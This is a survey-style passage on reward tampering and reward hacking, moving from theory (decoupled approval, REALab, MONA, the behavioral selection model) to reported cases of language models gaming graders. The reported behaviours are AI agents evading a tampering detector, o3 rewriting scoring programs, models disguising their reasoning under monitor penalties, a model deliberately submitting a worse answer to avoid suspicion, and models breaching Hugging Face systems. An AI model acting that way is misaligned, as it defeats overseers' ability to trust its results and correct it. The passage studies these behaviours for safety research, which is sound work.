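Limiting the corruption doesn't solve the problem by itself. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues constructed a set of environments in which at most two states are corrupt, many states have high rewards, and the agent can go anywhere and stay there. An agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the intended ones explores these environments, then settles in the state that seems best. But its observations are also consistent with that state having the lowest intended reward and another having the highest. With n states that might be corrupt, the agent's worst-case regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, or 0.9 for ten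 states. An agent that simply maximises observed reward does equally badly.

Both agents fail because they can learn a state's reward only by being in that state, so they get no evidence when the reward they observe there is too high. An agent can limit the damage by choosing at random among the states that look good enough, a method called quantilisation. If twenty states look good and at most two are corrupt, it ends up in a corrupt one at most a tenth of the time. This helps little if corrupt states are common among those that look good.

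### Reports from other states

The situation changes if the agent can learn about one state while it is in another. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues call this decoupled reinforcement learning and illustrate it with two states, each worth 0 or 1. The agent knows that at most one is corrupt. Each pair in the table gives the value of state 1, then state 2.

| Kind of feedback | Report received in state 1 | Report received in state 2 | Intended rewards that remain possible |
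|---|---|---|---|
| Each state reports on itself | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Each state reports on both | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

If each state reports only its own reward, the agent can rule out only (1, 0), which would require both states to be corrupt. If each state reports the rewards of both states, any intended rewards other than (0, 1) would make both reports wrong, so the agent knows that the intended rewards are (0, 1).

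In larger environments, the agent can take a majority vote. If at most q states are corrupt and more than 2q states report on the shower, most of those reports must be right. With q = 2, for example, five reports include at least three correct ones. One report from a state the designers have made safe is also enough. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues prove that if every state meets one of these conditions and the agent can get from any state to any other, it can learn all the intended rewards in finite expected time.

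Several existing ways of teaching values provide such reports. A robot in the living room could read a story in which someone cleans a house, watch a person do it, or receive a careful human evaluation of some other situation. The vote requires that corruption depend on where the agent is, not on what it is asking about. This assumption is reasonable for a faulty sensor but poor for a supervisor with a fixed misconception, who would give the same wrong answer everywhere and win the vote. If the number of corrupt states is unlimited, the impossibility result applies again, because all the reports could be wrong in the same way.

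### Judging one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) adapted this idea to neural networks. The agent learns from approval, a score that accounts for an action's long-term consequences, so it only has to choose the action with the highest approval at each step. But if the user scores the action the agent has just taken, that action may already have tampered with the score. The user could score each action before the agent takes it, but then the agent would have to wait for a person at every step.

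In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, and the user judges the other. Training then makes the judged action more or less likely, depending on its score.

Suppose the agent can either work, which has an approval of 1, or tamper, which has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to the next score it receives.

| Action taken | Action judged | Observed approval |
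|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 11 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 |

An ordinary agent always receives a score for the action it took, so it sees only the 1 and the 10 and learns to tamper. A decoupled agent sees all four rows. If it tampers with probability p, its average observed approval is

Judged action is "work": 1 + 10p

Judged action is "tamper": 0 + 10p

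Working comes out ahead by 1 whatever p is, because tampering raises both scores equally.

The same cancellation occurs in policy-gradient training, which adjusts a network's parameters θ directly. Each update is proportional to the observed approval times ∇log π(k), the direction that makes the judged action k more likely. If tampering adds an amount c that doesn't depend on k, its expected contribution to the update is

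E(c) · E(∇log π(k)) = E(c) · sum over k of ∇π(k) = E(c) · ∇1 = 0

The first step holds because the agent draws the two actions independently, and the last step holds because the action probabilities always sum to 1. The average update is therefore the same as with uncorrupted approval.

Independence at each step is not always enough, however. Suppose a Q-learning agent tampers 90% of the time during one stretch of training and 10% during another of equal length. Average corruption is then 9 in the first stretch and 1 in the second. Because both actions come from the same policy, 90% of the judgements of tampering fall in the first stretch, when scores are inflated. Over the whole period, the agent sees these averages:

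- Tamper: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2
- Work: 0.1 × (1 + 9) + 0.9 × (1 + 1) = 2.8

The agent learns to prefer tampering, although working had the higher expected score in each stretch. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to judgements of actions the agent was unlikely to select. Both stretches in the example then count equally, and the averages become 5 for tampering and 6 for working. They ran a similar two-action problem 100 times with each method. The corrected agent favoured the right action more than 80% of the time in 98 runs, compared with 15 runs without the correction and none for an agent judged on its own actions.

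### REALab

Most simulators deliver the reward through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) introduced a three-dimensional environment without such a channel. The reward is stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw like any other object.

Uesato and colleagues tested their agents there on a task of collecting apples. Small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple is worth 10 and sits behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small ones first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the value read from the blocks ever differed from the correct value by more than 10.

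| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average intended return |
|---|---|---|
| Secure reward, not read from the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |
| Reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
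| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent with a secure reward had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate probably reflects accidental collisions. With policy gradients, decoupled approval reduced tampering to that level. Approval without decoupling also reduced tampering a lot, because an agent that looks only one step ahead doesn't seek out the blocks. This agent collected apples as intended and tampered when its route happened to pass a block. With policy gradients, decoupling reduced tampering by much more than the variation between training runs, but it raised the return by only 0.3, which is within that variation.

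The penalty failed because the agent learned to evade the detector. A network trained to detect tampering caught every previously unseen case by a standard agent. When the network detected tampering by a new agent, that agent was penalised and the episode ended. The new agent learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Decoupled approval got better results, even though its user made no attempt to recognise tampering.

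These results depend on a very good judge. The approval scores came from a network that the researchers had trained with secure access to the correct rewards. Designers wouldn't have that access if every feedback channel could be corrupted. Decoupling also makes judging harder for humans, because they have to assess an action whose results they won't see.

The proof assumes that tampering changes the scores of all judged actions equally. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, since some actions are self-aggrandising, meaning they raise only their own scores. Suppose tampering adds 10 to the approval of tampering and nothing to the approval of working. If the agent tampers with probability p, the average approval is then 10p for tampering and 1 for working, so training favours working only while the agent tampers less than 10% of the time. An agent that starts below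 this level should improve, but one that starts above it will tamper more and more. Uesato and colleagues suspect that something like this explains their success in REALab, where the assumption doesn't strictly hold either. Persuasion is likely to be self-aggrandising. For example, an assistant that convinces its user that frequent reminders are good for them raises the approval of reminders but not of everything else it might do.

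### A sealed room and a short episode

The other change to training limits how far ahead the agent is rewarded for planning. Cohen's later argument that advanced agents will seize control of their reward depends on a long horizon, and he had already helped design an agent without one. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an idealised agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. The episode ends when the operator opens the door to leave.

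The agent maximises reward only within the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received all of that episode's reward. Taking over the world would therefore not increase the reward it maximises, even if it could work out exactly how to do so.

The agent sometimes lets a human mentor choose its actions for an entire episode, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero and that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The proof assumes that the agent's initial hypotheses include the truth about its whole environment, a requirement that makes the agent impossible to run in practice. The room also does not prevent the agent from deceiving the operator inside it, since a false but convincing answer can earn reward before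 the door opens.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

An agent that cares only about its next reward is of little use for long tasks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, have an overseer supply the foresight. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent learns to maximise

immediate reward + overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later

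An ordinary agent uses the rewards it later receives in place of the second term, so training can reinforce a strategy that nobody understands if it eventually leads to high reward. Under MONA, an early step of that strategy gets no extra reward unless the overseer can see why it is useful.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent must combine at least two steps to get an undeserved reward because no single step is enough. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to show that, when choosing an action, a MONA agent has an incentive to influence the current state, reward and approval, but not later ones. An ordinary agent has an incentive to influence the later ones too.

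The experiments used three environments and gave the ordinary and MONA agents the same rewards at the same steps. The agents' training differed only in whether rewards from later steps influenced the training of earlier steps.

In the first environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Across ten training runs for each method, the ordinary agent received more reward than the MONA agent but did worse on independent tests.

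In the second environment, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone whether to accept it. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. The researchers arranged the data so that the correct answer was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while a rule based on income and expenses was right 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

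The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher, and its monitor penalties were also close to zero. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, the summary for the Welsh woman praised her low debt-to-income ratio, while the one for the English woman warned that she had very little disposable income. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not.

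The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both and be rewarded twice. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. If pushing in one box takes 5 steps, and blocking the camera and pushing in both takes 15, the total rewards are 0.95 and 1.85, so an ordinary agent blocks the camera. The MONA agent's approval at each step is the value of the resulting position to an agent that intends to push in only one box. Moving a box towards the camera doesn't increase that value. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) summarises the released data from experiments with neural networks. Ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, while MONA led to reward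 hacking in 0% and the intended behaviour in 99.9%.

Results from a fourth environment were inconclusive. Two models bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to collude. The models tried colluding, including by hiding their price limits in the size of their opening bids, but settled on honest bidding under both training methods. The clear results therefore come from tasks where the researchers had built in a two-stage trick that the agent could find.

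### How much the overseer must foresee

A MONA agent misses any strategy whose value the overseer can't recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent would probably never have learned it, since no overseer would have approved. The agent can still improve on an expert, however. If the approval for each action is the exact value of following the expert's policy afterwards, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because it picks the best action at every step by that measure.

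The forecast doesn't have to be very accurate. When the researchers added random noise to the approval in Camera Dropbox, the agent had to look several steps ahead to do the task reliably, but even with a lot of noise there was a horizon at which it performed well without hacking. With no approval at all, it needed a longer horizon to complete the task. A longer horizon usually makes an agent more capable and gives it more opportunity to hack, but not always. In one constructed problem, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take a path worth 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead takes one worth −91.

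It matters more that the forecast doesn't depend on what actually happens. Farquhar and colleagues tried a seemingly sensible way to judge loan summaries, in which a separate, frozen model read each summary and made the decision, and the result was scored. The hack came back. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. A prediction market could fail in a similar way, because traders might notice the hidden signal, correctly predict a high reward, and have no reason to mention the signal. If an overseer waits for the real outcome and rewards that, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

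Heath has begun to test what happens when the approval comes from a learned model. He trained one classifier to predict whether an action in Camera Dropbox belonged to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it belonged to the hack, then used the difference between their predictions as approval. In his best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and he ran most settings only once. An agent that has barely learned to push boxes can't hack either, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety, as Heath acknowledges. His design also requires examples labelled as hacking, whereas MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognise hacking.

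### Persuasion and single-step tampering

A MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, for example by making the overseer believe that the action will turn out well. Letting the agent explain itself may help the overseer judge an unfamiliar plan, but it also gives the agent a chance to mislead them. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA can't prevent flattery in a chatbot, since a flattering reply earns its rating in a single step. Decoupled approval doesn't prevent it either, because people who like flattery will approve of it whenever they are asked.

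A short horizon also does not prevent tampering that raises the reward immediately. Suppose that, on the board with two switches, the parameters are correct and a rock is in the goal area, for a reward of −1. An agent next to the rock parameter's tile can step on it and immediately raise the reward to 1. A short-sighted agent has no reason to cross the board to reach the tile, but it does have a reason to step on it if it is already nearby, unless the overseer's disapproval outweighs the gain. The agents in REALab that were trained on approval of their own actions behaved much like this.

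Decoupling would help in such cases, since the step onto the tile would be independent of the action being judged. But designers would have to give up the immediate reward and rely on approval alone, because the environment can only reward the action the agent actually took.

Both methods also require designers to decide how much counts as one step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps small enough that the overseer can evaluate them accurately and no single step can do unacceptable harm. Uesato and colleagues point out that people find it easier to judge large actions, such as going to a particular place, than individual motor commands. But a large action can contain a long series of smaller ones that together amount to tampering. Nobody knows how small the steps would have to be for an agent much more capable than its overseer.

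Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct. They also noted that a model may still attempt a multi-step hack after the reward for it is removed, since it may have picked up the tendency elsewhere in its training. Camera Dropbox provides some encouraging evidence. When the researchers started with a network that always blocked the camera, MONA training replaced this behaviour with the intended one in about as many steps as it took to train a new network.

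## Whether trained models behave as the theory predicts

Most arguments for expecting an agent to tamper assume it chooses actions for the reward they bring. AIXI does this by definition, but a neural network trained with reward may have learned to pursue something else. Everitt and colleagues limited their results to the objective used in training. A proof that a design removes the incentive to tamper therefore doesn't establish what a network trained under that design will try to do.

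### Reward as a cause of habits

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known version of this objection in 2022. It concerns policy-gradient training, in which the reward only determines how much each update strengthens or weakens an action. The training works even if the network never predicts or represents the reward.

Suppose people train a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Just before each press, the network is processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens the computations that led to tidying. If the robot later discovers that the button controls its training, it still has no reason to press the button, because it has never learned to act for the button's sake. It even has a reason not to press it, since doing so would train it to press buttons, and it would then put away less rubbish. Omohundro expected agents to protect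 their goals for the same reason. If the objection is right, a trained network may judge future plans by its present objective without help from a designer.

Training that selects for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because it selects just as strongly for agents that pursue anything that always accompanied the reward. If the button press followed the tidying in all of 1,000 episodes, a network that aims at tidying and one that aims at the button press both score 1,000, so the scores give no reason to expect the second. Similarly, natural selection favoured animals that left many descendants, but few animals make plans about how many descendants they will have.

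Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward, which would include any profitable tampering. They require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, and no real agent does that. The effect of rarely tried actions is easy to calculate for a policy that gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities in the standard way. The average adjustment to the score of action k is proportional to

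π(k) × (reward for k − average reward)

Suppose two ordinary ways of doing a task each have a probability of about 0.5 and earn rewards of 1.2 and 0.8, while a tampering action has a probability of one in a million and earns a reward of 10. The adjustment towards the better ordinary action is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, while the adjustment towards tampering is 0.000001 × 9 = 0.000009. The agent will therefore probably settle on a good way of doing the task long before it tries to tamper.

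The objection is weaker for agents that do aim at reward because they predict the reward of each possible plan and choose the best, like those of Ring and Orseau and of Cohen. *When is reward ever the optimization target* notes that the essayist Gwern goes further and regards reward as the target of a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

The objection also does not rule out tampering. The agents in REALab could hardly avoid bumping into the blocks that stored their reward, so training could reinforce moving them. The agents learned to do this without needing any concept of reward. A model can therefore interfere with its reward process without doing so for the sake of reward, and much of the evidence shows only whether a model interferes, not why.

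### Why training might favour models that think about their grading

Unlike the robot, a language model can already have thoughts about reward for reinforcement learning to strengthen, because it was first trained on text about the subject. Turner has accepted this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to make it a model's main motive.

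In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) propose a general account of what training favours. A motive gains influence over a model if it leads to behaviour that causes training to strengthen that motive. To use invented figures, suppose a coding model's reward is the number of tests its program passes, and four of the 100 tests are wrong, so a correct program fails them.

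| What the model aims at | Correct tests passed | Wrong tests passed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program the user wanted | 96 | 0 | 96 |
| High reward | 96 | 4 | 100 |
| A long-term goal that requires it to do well in training | 96 | 4 | 100 |
| The program the user wanted, plus a habit of satisfying any test it can see | 96 | 4 | 100 |

The motive the designers intended receives the least reward. Training can't select among the other three, which Mallen and Shlegeris call reward-seeking, scheming and a "kludge" of separate motives. These three would lead to very different behaviour once nobody was grading the model.

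A single general aim has an advantage over a collection of habits because it also works in unfamiliar training environments, where the model has no suitable habit yet. But developers may use only a few kinds of reward function, and then one habit for each might be enough. Training is also far from perfect, and Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that many current models probably finish it without learning some kinds of cheating that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them.

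Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) gives a reason to expect reward-seeking rather than scheming. A schemer has to remember that it wants reward only as a means to something else. That extra reasoning never changes its behaviour in training, so it may fade and leave a model that seeks reward for its own sake. This is plausible, but nobody has observed it. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the whole approach leaves out how an AI's reflection might change its motives.

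The selection argument also implies that training can reinforce tampering only if the tampering changes the number used to train the model, so training does not strengthen a tendency to edit only the reward recorded in a log file. A model could still learn to care about the log file if passing the tests was the easiest way to raise the logged number during training. It might then edit the file at the first opportunity.

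### From flattery to editing the scoring code

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) tested whether mild cheating could lead to reward tampering. The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, beginning with flattery, and then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model edited the code in far less than 1% of trials, although the researchers had never trained it to do so.

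Turner counts this as evidence for his view, since the model had an obvious opportunity to tamper and nearly always ignored it. The result fits a learned habit of cheating better than a strong desire for reward, which should have led to tampering far more often. It also shows that such a habit can lead a model to edit its reward function. Current-reward-function optimisation would remove the gain from editing the code, but not a habit the model had learned in earlier training.

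A year later, cheating had become common in models that nobody had deliberately taught to cheat. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. An early version of OpenAI's model o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of software tasks. It cheated in roughly 30% of runs on a set of research-engineering tasks, and on one of these it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that the difference arose partly because the model could read the whole scoring program in the research-engineering tasks. The model sometimes altered the scoring program or the way the program measured results, and sometimes found an answer that the program had already calculated.

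The model often identified its own behaviour as wrong. After it produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR also ran a task 20 times with each of several added instructions, and *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reprints the results.

| Addition to the prompt | Runs in which the model planned to cheat |
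|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The results will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

None of the instructions in the table came close to stopping the cheating. The table doesn't show that asking for intended methods makes cheating worse, because with 20 runs per prompt, differences of this size could easily be chance. People who attempted METR's tasks could earn money for high scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way.

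METR points out that the model gets no reward for its score in these evaluations, so the cheating is best understood as a habit that was presumably rewarded in similar training environments. A desire for reward could also produce it, if the model treated the evaluation as training, but the experiment can't show that. Some of the behaviour only exploited poor tests, but rewriting the scoring program is reward-function tampering whatever the model's motive.

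Turner classes almost all the cheating seen in language models as specification gaming, which is hard to reconcile with cases in which a model replaces the program that scores it. A commenter on his follow-up essay about the reward hacking of 2025 similarly objects that an attack on a scoring function can also count as gaming an instruction to produce a good score. Another commenter suggests asking where the model intervenes in the causal chain from action to reward. This is close to the approach of Everitt and colleagues, and it is more useful to a designer than judging the model's motives. If models alter the scoring program, for example, designers can keep it out of reach or make sure that altering it brings no gain during training.

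### Reasoning about the grader

Researchers have also looked for evidence of motive in what models write while they work on a problem. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) studied versions of o3 saved during training aimed only at improving its abilities, before any safety training. They measured "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone might grade, reward or monitor the model when the scenario doesn't mention any of this.

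Metagaming increased during this training, in tests of both alignment and ability. In the alignment tests, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a test where the length of the model's reasoning hardly changed. In another test, the researchers told the model that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment. Reasoning about being evaluated rose sharply over training in this version, but not in a control version where scoring below the threshold would block deployment.

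These results show that the model had a detailed picture of its grading process, but not that it was pursuing reward. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare during the same period of training, so it alone can't explain the increase. A sentence such as "this will get a high reward" can also be a loose way of saying that an answer is good. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* doubts that the published transcripts show metagaming at all.

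Later safety training had uneven effects. In a test where the model could falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test with an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the test with the deployment threshold, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working out whether the large improvement in the first test meant that the model had started to act well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about grading.

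*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simpler experiment, in which a user asks for one kind of number but other data in the prompt suggests that the grader rewards a different kind. The late version of o3 followed this hint more often than the early version or the version OpenAI released. It sometimes did so even when it was told that this was misaligned and warned that people would review its reasoning. In some of these cases, it concluded that the warning was a bluff.

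One commenter argues that only a simple reward-seeker would behave so openly, since a schemer would hide its intentions. The experimenter replies that nobody can tell what kind of model it is. In its reasoning, the model often concludes that nobody will check, or that the designers want it to use the hint. It also had not yet had any safety training, so it had little reason to think following the hint would count against it.

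### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied these models without relying on what the models write. If a model acts on what its grader rewards, changing its beliefs about the grader should change its behaviour. The team therefore gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs about the grader.

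The researchers generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and other documents. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader favours one style of code and OpenAI's leadership favours another. In the other set, the two styles are swapped. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set and compared the code the copies wrote. The documents described only these preferences and never showed an AI acting on them, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

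The method needs the second authority because, if the documents mentioned only the grader's taste, a model that aims to please users might infer that users share that taste. When the two authorities disagree, the model has to choose between them. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in a prompt, because models sometimes recognised such prompts as tests and gave the answer they predicted the testers would prefer.

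If R is the share of programs written in a particular style, the measure is

Gap = logit(R when the grader wants the style and the other authority doesn't) − logit(R when the preferences are reversed)

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model sides with its grader. The logarithm prevents the measure from shrinking just because a rate is already close to 0% or 100%.

The most important test measured honesty rather than style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a particular tool, then choose between keeping that promise and completing a coding task. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finished tasks while the leadership wants honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise and the gap calculated from those rates.

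| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finished tasks | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. By default, it seems to have acted as though its grader rewarded only finished tasks. When it learned that the grader rewards honesty, it usually kept its promise, even though the leadership supposedly wanted the task done. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

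Several controls support this interpretation. For coding style, averaged across 14 sets of tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew over training, but the gaps between other authorities, including users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, changed comparatively little. The model had therefore not just become more responsive to documents about authority in general. Højmark and colleagues also trained models to please a known authority, and the method usually identified the right one. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The model it was built from had already leaned that way.

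The team then tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to alter the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points in the model based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original, and 15 points in the model based on Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 in the original. The documents didn't mention any of the tricks these models had learned, so the training seems to have taught them something broader.

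This is the best evidence so far that training can produce pursuit of reward, at least in the sense that behaviour depends on beliefs about the grader. It does not show whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and the definition deliberately covers both. The evidence about training over time comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. The method needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably, so failing to find reward-seeking in another model would be weak evidence that the other model does not seek reward.

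None of these models tried to take control of the grader in the experiment, so the result bears more directly on how models learn from feedback. A direct learner treats a person's judgement as evidence of what the person wants, whereas the late version of o3 often treated satisfying the grader as the goal. Methods based on approval, such as MONA, can work with such a model only as long as the approval is right.

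### When cheating spreads

Rogero summarises a November 2025 study in which Anthropic found that learning to cheat on coding tasks, a form of reward hacking, made a model far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

The result looks more like a learned tendency that spread than a plan to obtain reward, because sabotaging safety research is not an obvious way to pass coding tests. The difference in behavior between conversations and complex tasks also fits the idea of a kludge, in which separate motives operate in separate settings. As a possible mechanism, Wang and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for shortcuts learns to treat the evaluator as distinct from the task, and can apply this lesson in many places.

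Anthropic's most successful remedy was to tell the model during training that reward hacking was allowed, a method called inoculation prompting. If the model gets a high score by taking a shortcut that its instructions forbid, training strengthens disobedience. If the shortcut is permitted, training instead strengthens an action consistent with following instructions. Mallen and Shlegeris describe this as changing the intended behaviour to match the behaviour that is already rewarded.

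Armstrong's example of the button and the inspector has the same structure, since the same action can be misconduct or obedience depending on the intention. Inoculation prompting therefore changes what counts as tampering, whereas the formal design principles change the incentive to tamper. The model may still exploit a bad test, and developers still have to fix the test. Rogero notes that researchers don't understand well why inoculation prompting works and have found gaps in it. According to Højmark and colleagues, it can still lead to undesirable behaviour in other settings.

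### Penalties that teach concealment

The more obvious remedy is to detect cheating and penalise it. METR warned in 2025 that this may teach a model to cheat in ways the detector misses. REALab's agents had already done so when researchers penalised them for detected tampering. METR recommended repairing the scoring program whenever a monitor finds an exploit.

The same problem can affect a model's written reasoning. A monitor that reads the reasoning can help detect cheating. But if developers include the monitor's verdict in the training signal, the model may learn to disguise its reasoning and keep cheating, as Rogero reports from a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI. This can happen without any wish to deceive, because the penalty acts on what the model writes about a shortcut, and training can reduce the penalty by changing the description without changing the behaviour.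 In the terms of the corrupted-reward model, the overseer's information about the shortcuts gets worse as the score improves.

Models may also take their grader into account without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite several of Anthropic's system cards, which report a developer's tests of a new model. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, internal activity differed between environments that were easy to exploit and ones that were not, and the difference grew over training. When Anthropic suppressed the activity that represented the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

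The last of these findings is important because it is causal. It shows that a representation of the grader helped the model earn reward, which is one requirement of reward-seeking. It does not show that reward was the model's goal, since a student can think about the examiner and still care about the subject. The finding gives designers a reason to judge training methods by more than a model's written reasoning.

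### Cheating by the models of 2026

In 2026, attempts to cheat became more elaborate. Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one coding benchmark, including by trying to obtain the grading rubric. The software company Cursor examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on another benchmark and judged that the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working it out in 63% of the successful ones. The Cursor result mainly reflects a poor test, because solutions were available to find, and is weak evidence about whether the model would interfere with a well-protected test.

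Other cases involve concealment. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because it reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A simple habit of maximising the visible score would not explain why the model gave up some of that score to avoid getting caught. The model was considering how an overseer would react, which is the ability that makes feedback tampering possible, though a single transcript can't establish a lasting aim.

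In the most serious case, in July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, and several other victims. The models were apparently trying to cheat on their assigned tests. Rogero recounts that they had already been exploiting one of OpenAI's internal systems for more than two months. After a crash revealed this, OpenAI removed their access, repaired the faults and continued training. Within days, the models had found a new way to use the same system.

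Since this happened during training, success could have strengthened the behaviour. The incident is consistent with either a well-practised habit of finding exploits or a more general pursuit of scores. It supports Dewey's concern that security around a reward process will eventually fail against capable agents. It doesn't confirm Cohen's stronger prediction that an agent will seize lasting control of its reward, because these models seem to have acted to improve their results on particular tests.

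It is less clear that cheating becomes more frequent as models improve. Rogero lists two studies in which more capable models generally cheated more, though each found an exception in one developer's models. In a third study, more capable models cheated less. Cheating also occurs outside tests. In a study of real coding sessions, nearly 2% contained severe cases in which a model overstated its success or weakened a check on its work. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes current misalignment as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluations. That seems a fair reading of these cases, since they are too focused on scores to be random but don't all fit a single goal.

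### Offering a model its reward

Turner has proposed a demanding standard for deciding whether a trained model pursues reward itself. When the model can either get reward or complete the task, but not both, it should choose reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. It should also act on the reward signal itself, and the behaviour should come from ordinary training. None of the experiments above meets this standard, although most were not designed to test it.

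Redwood Research describes a more direct approach called an honest test. Developers put a model in an isolated computer, truthfully offer it full control over its own training there, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about its current reward should accept, even if it knows the developers may then not deploy it. A refusal is hard to interpret, because a model that has learned the intended goal and a model that wants to keep its influence after training should both refuse.

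The test also works only if the model believes the offer. The late version of o3 sometimes dismissed a plain warning about human review as a bluff, so it might well suspect that the offer is a trap. Training models to refuse such offers might only teach them that the offers are never real.
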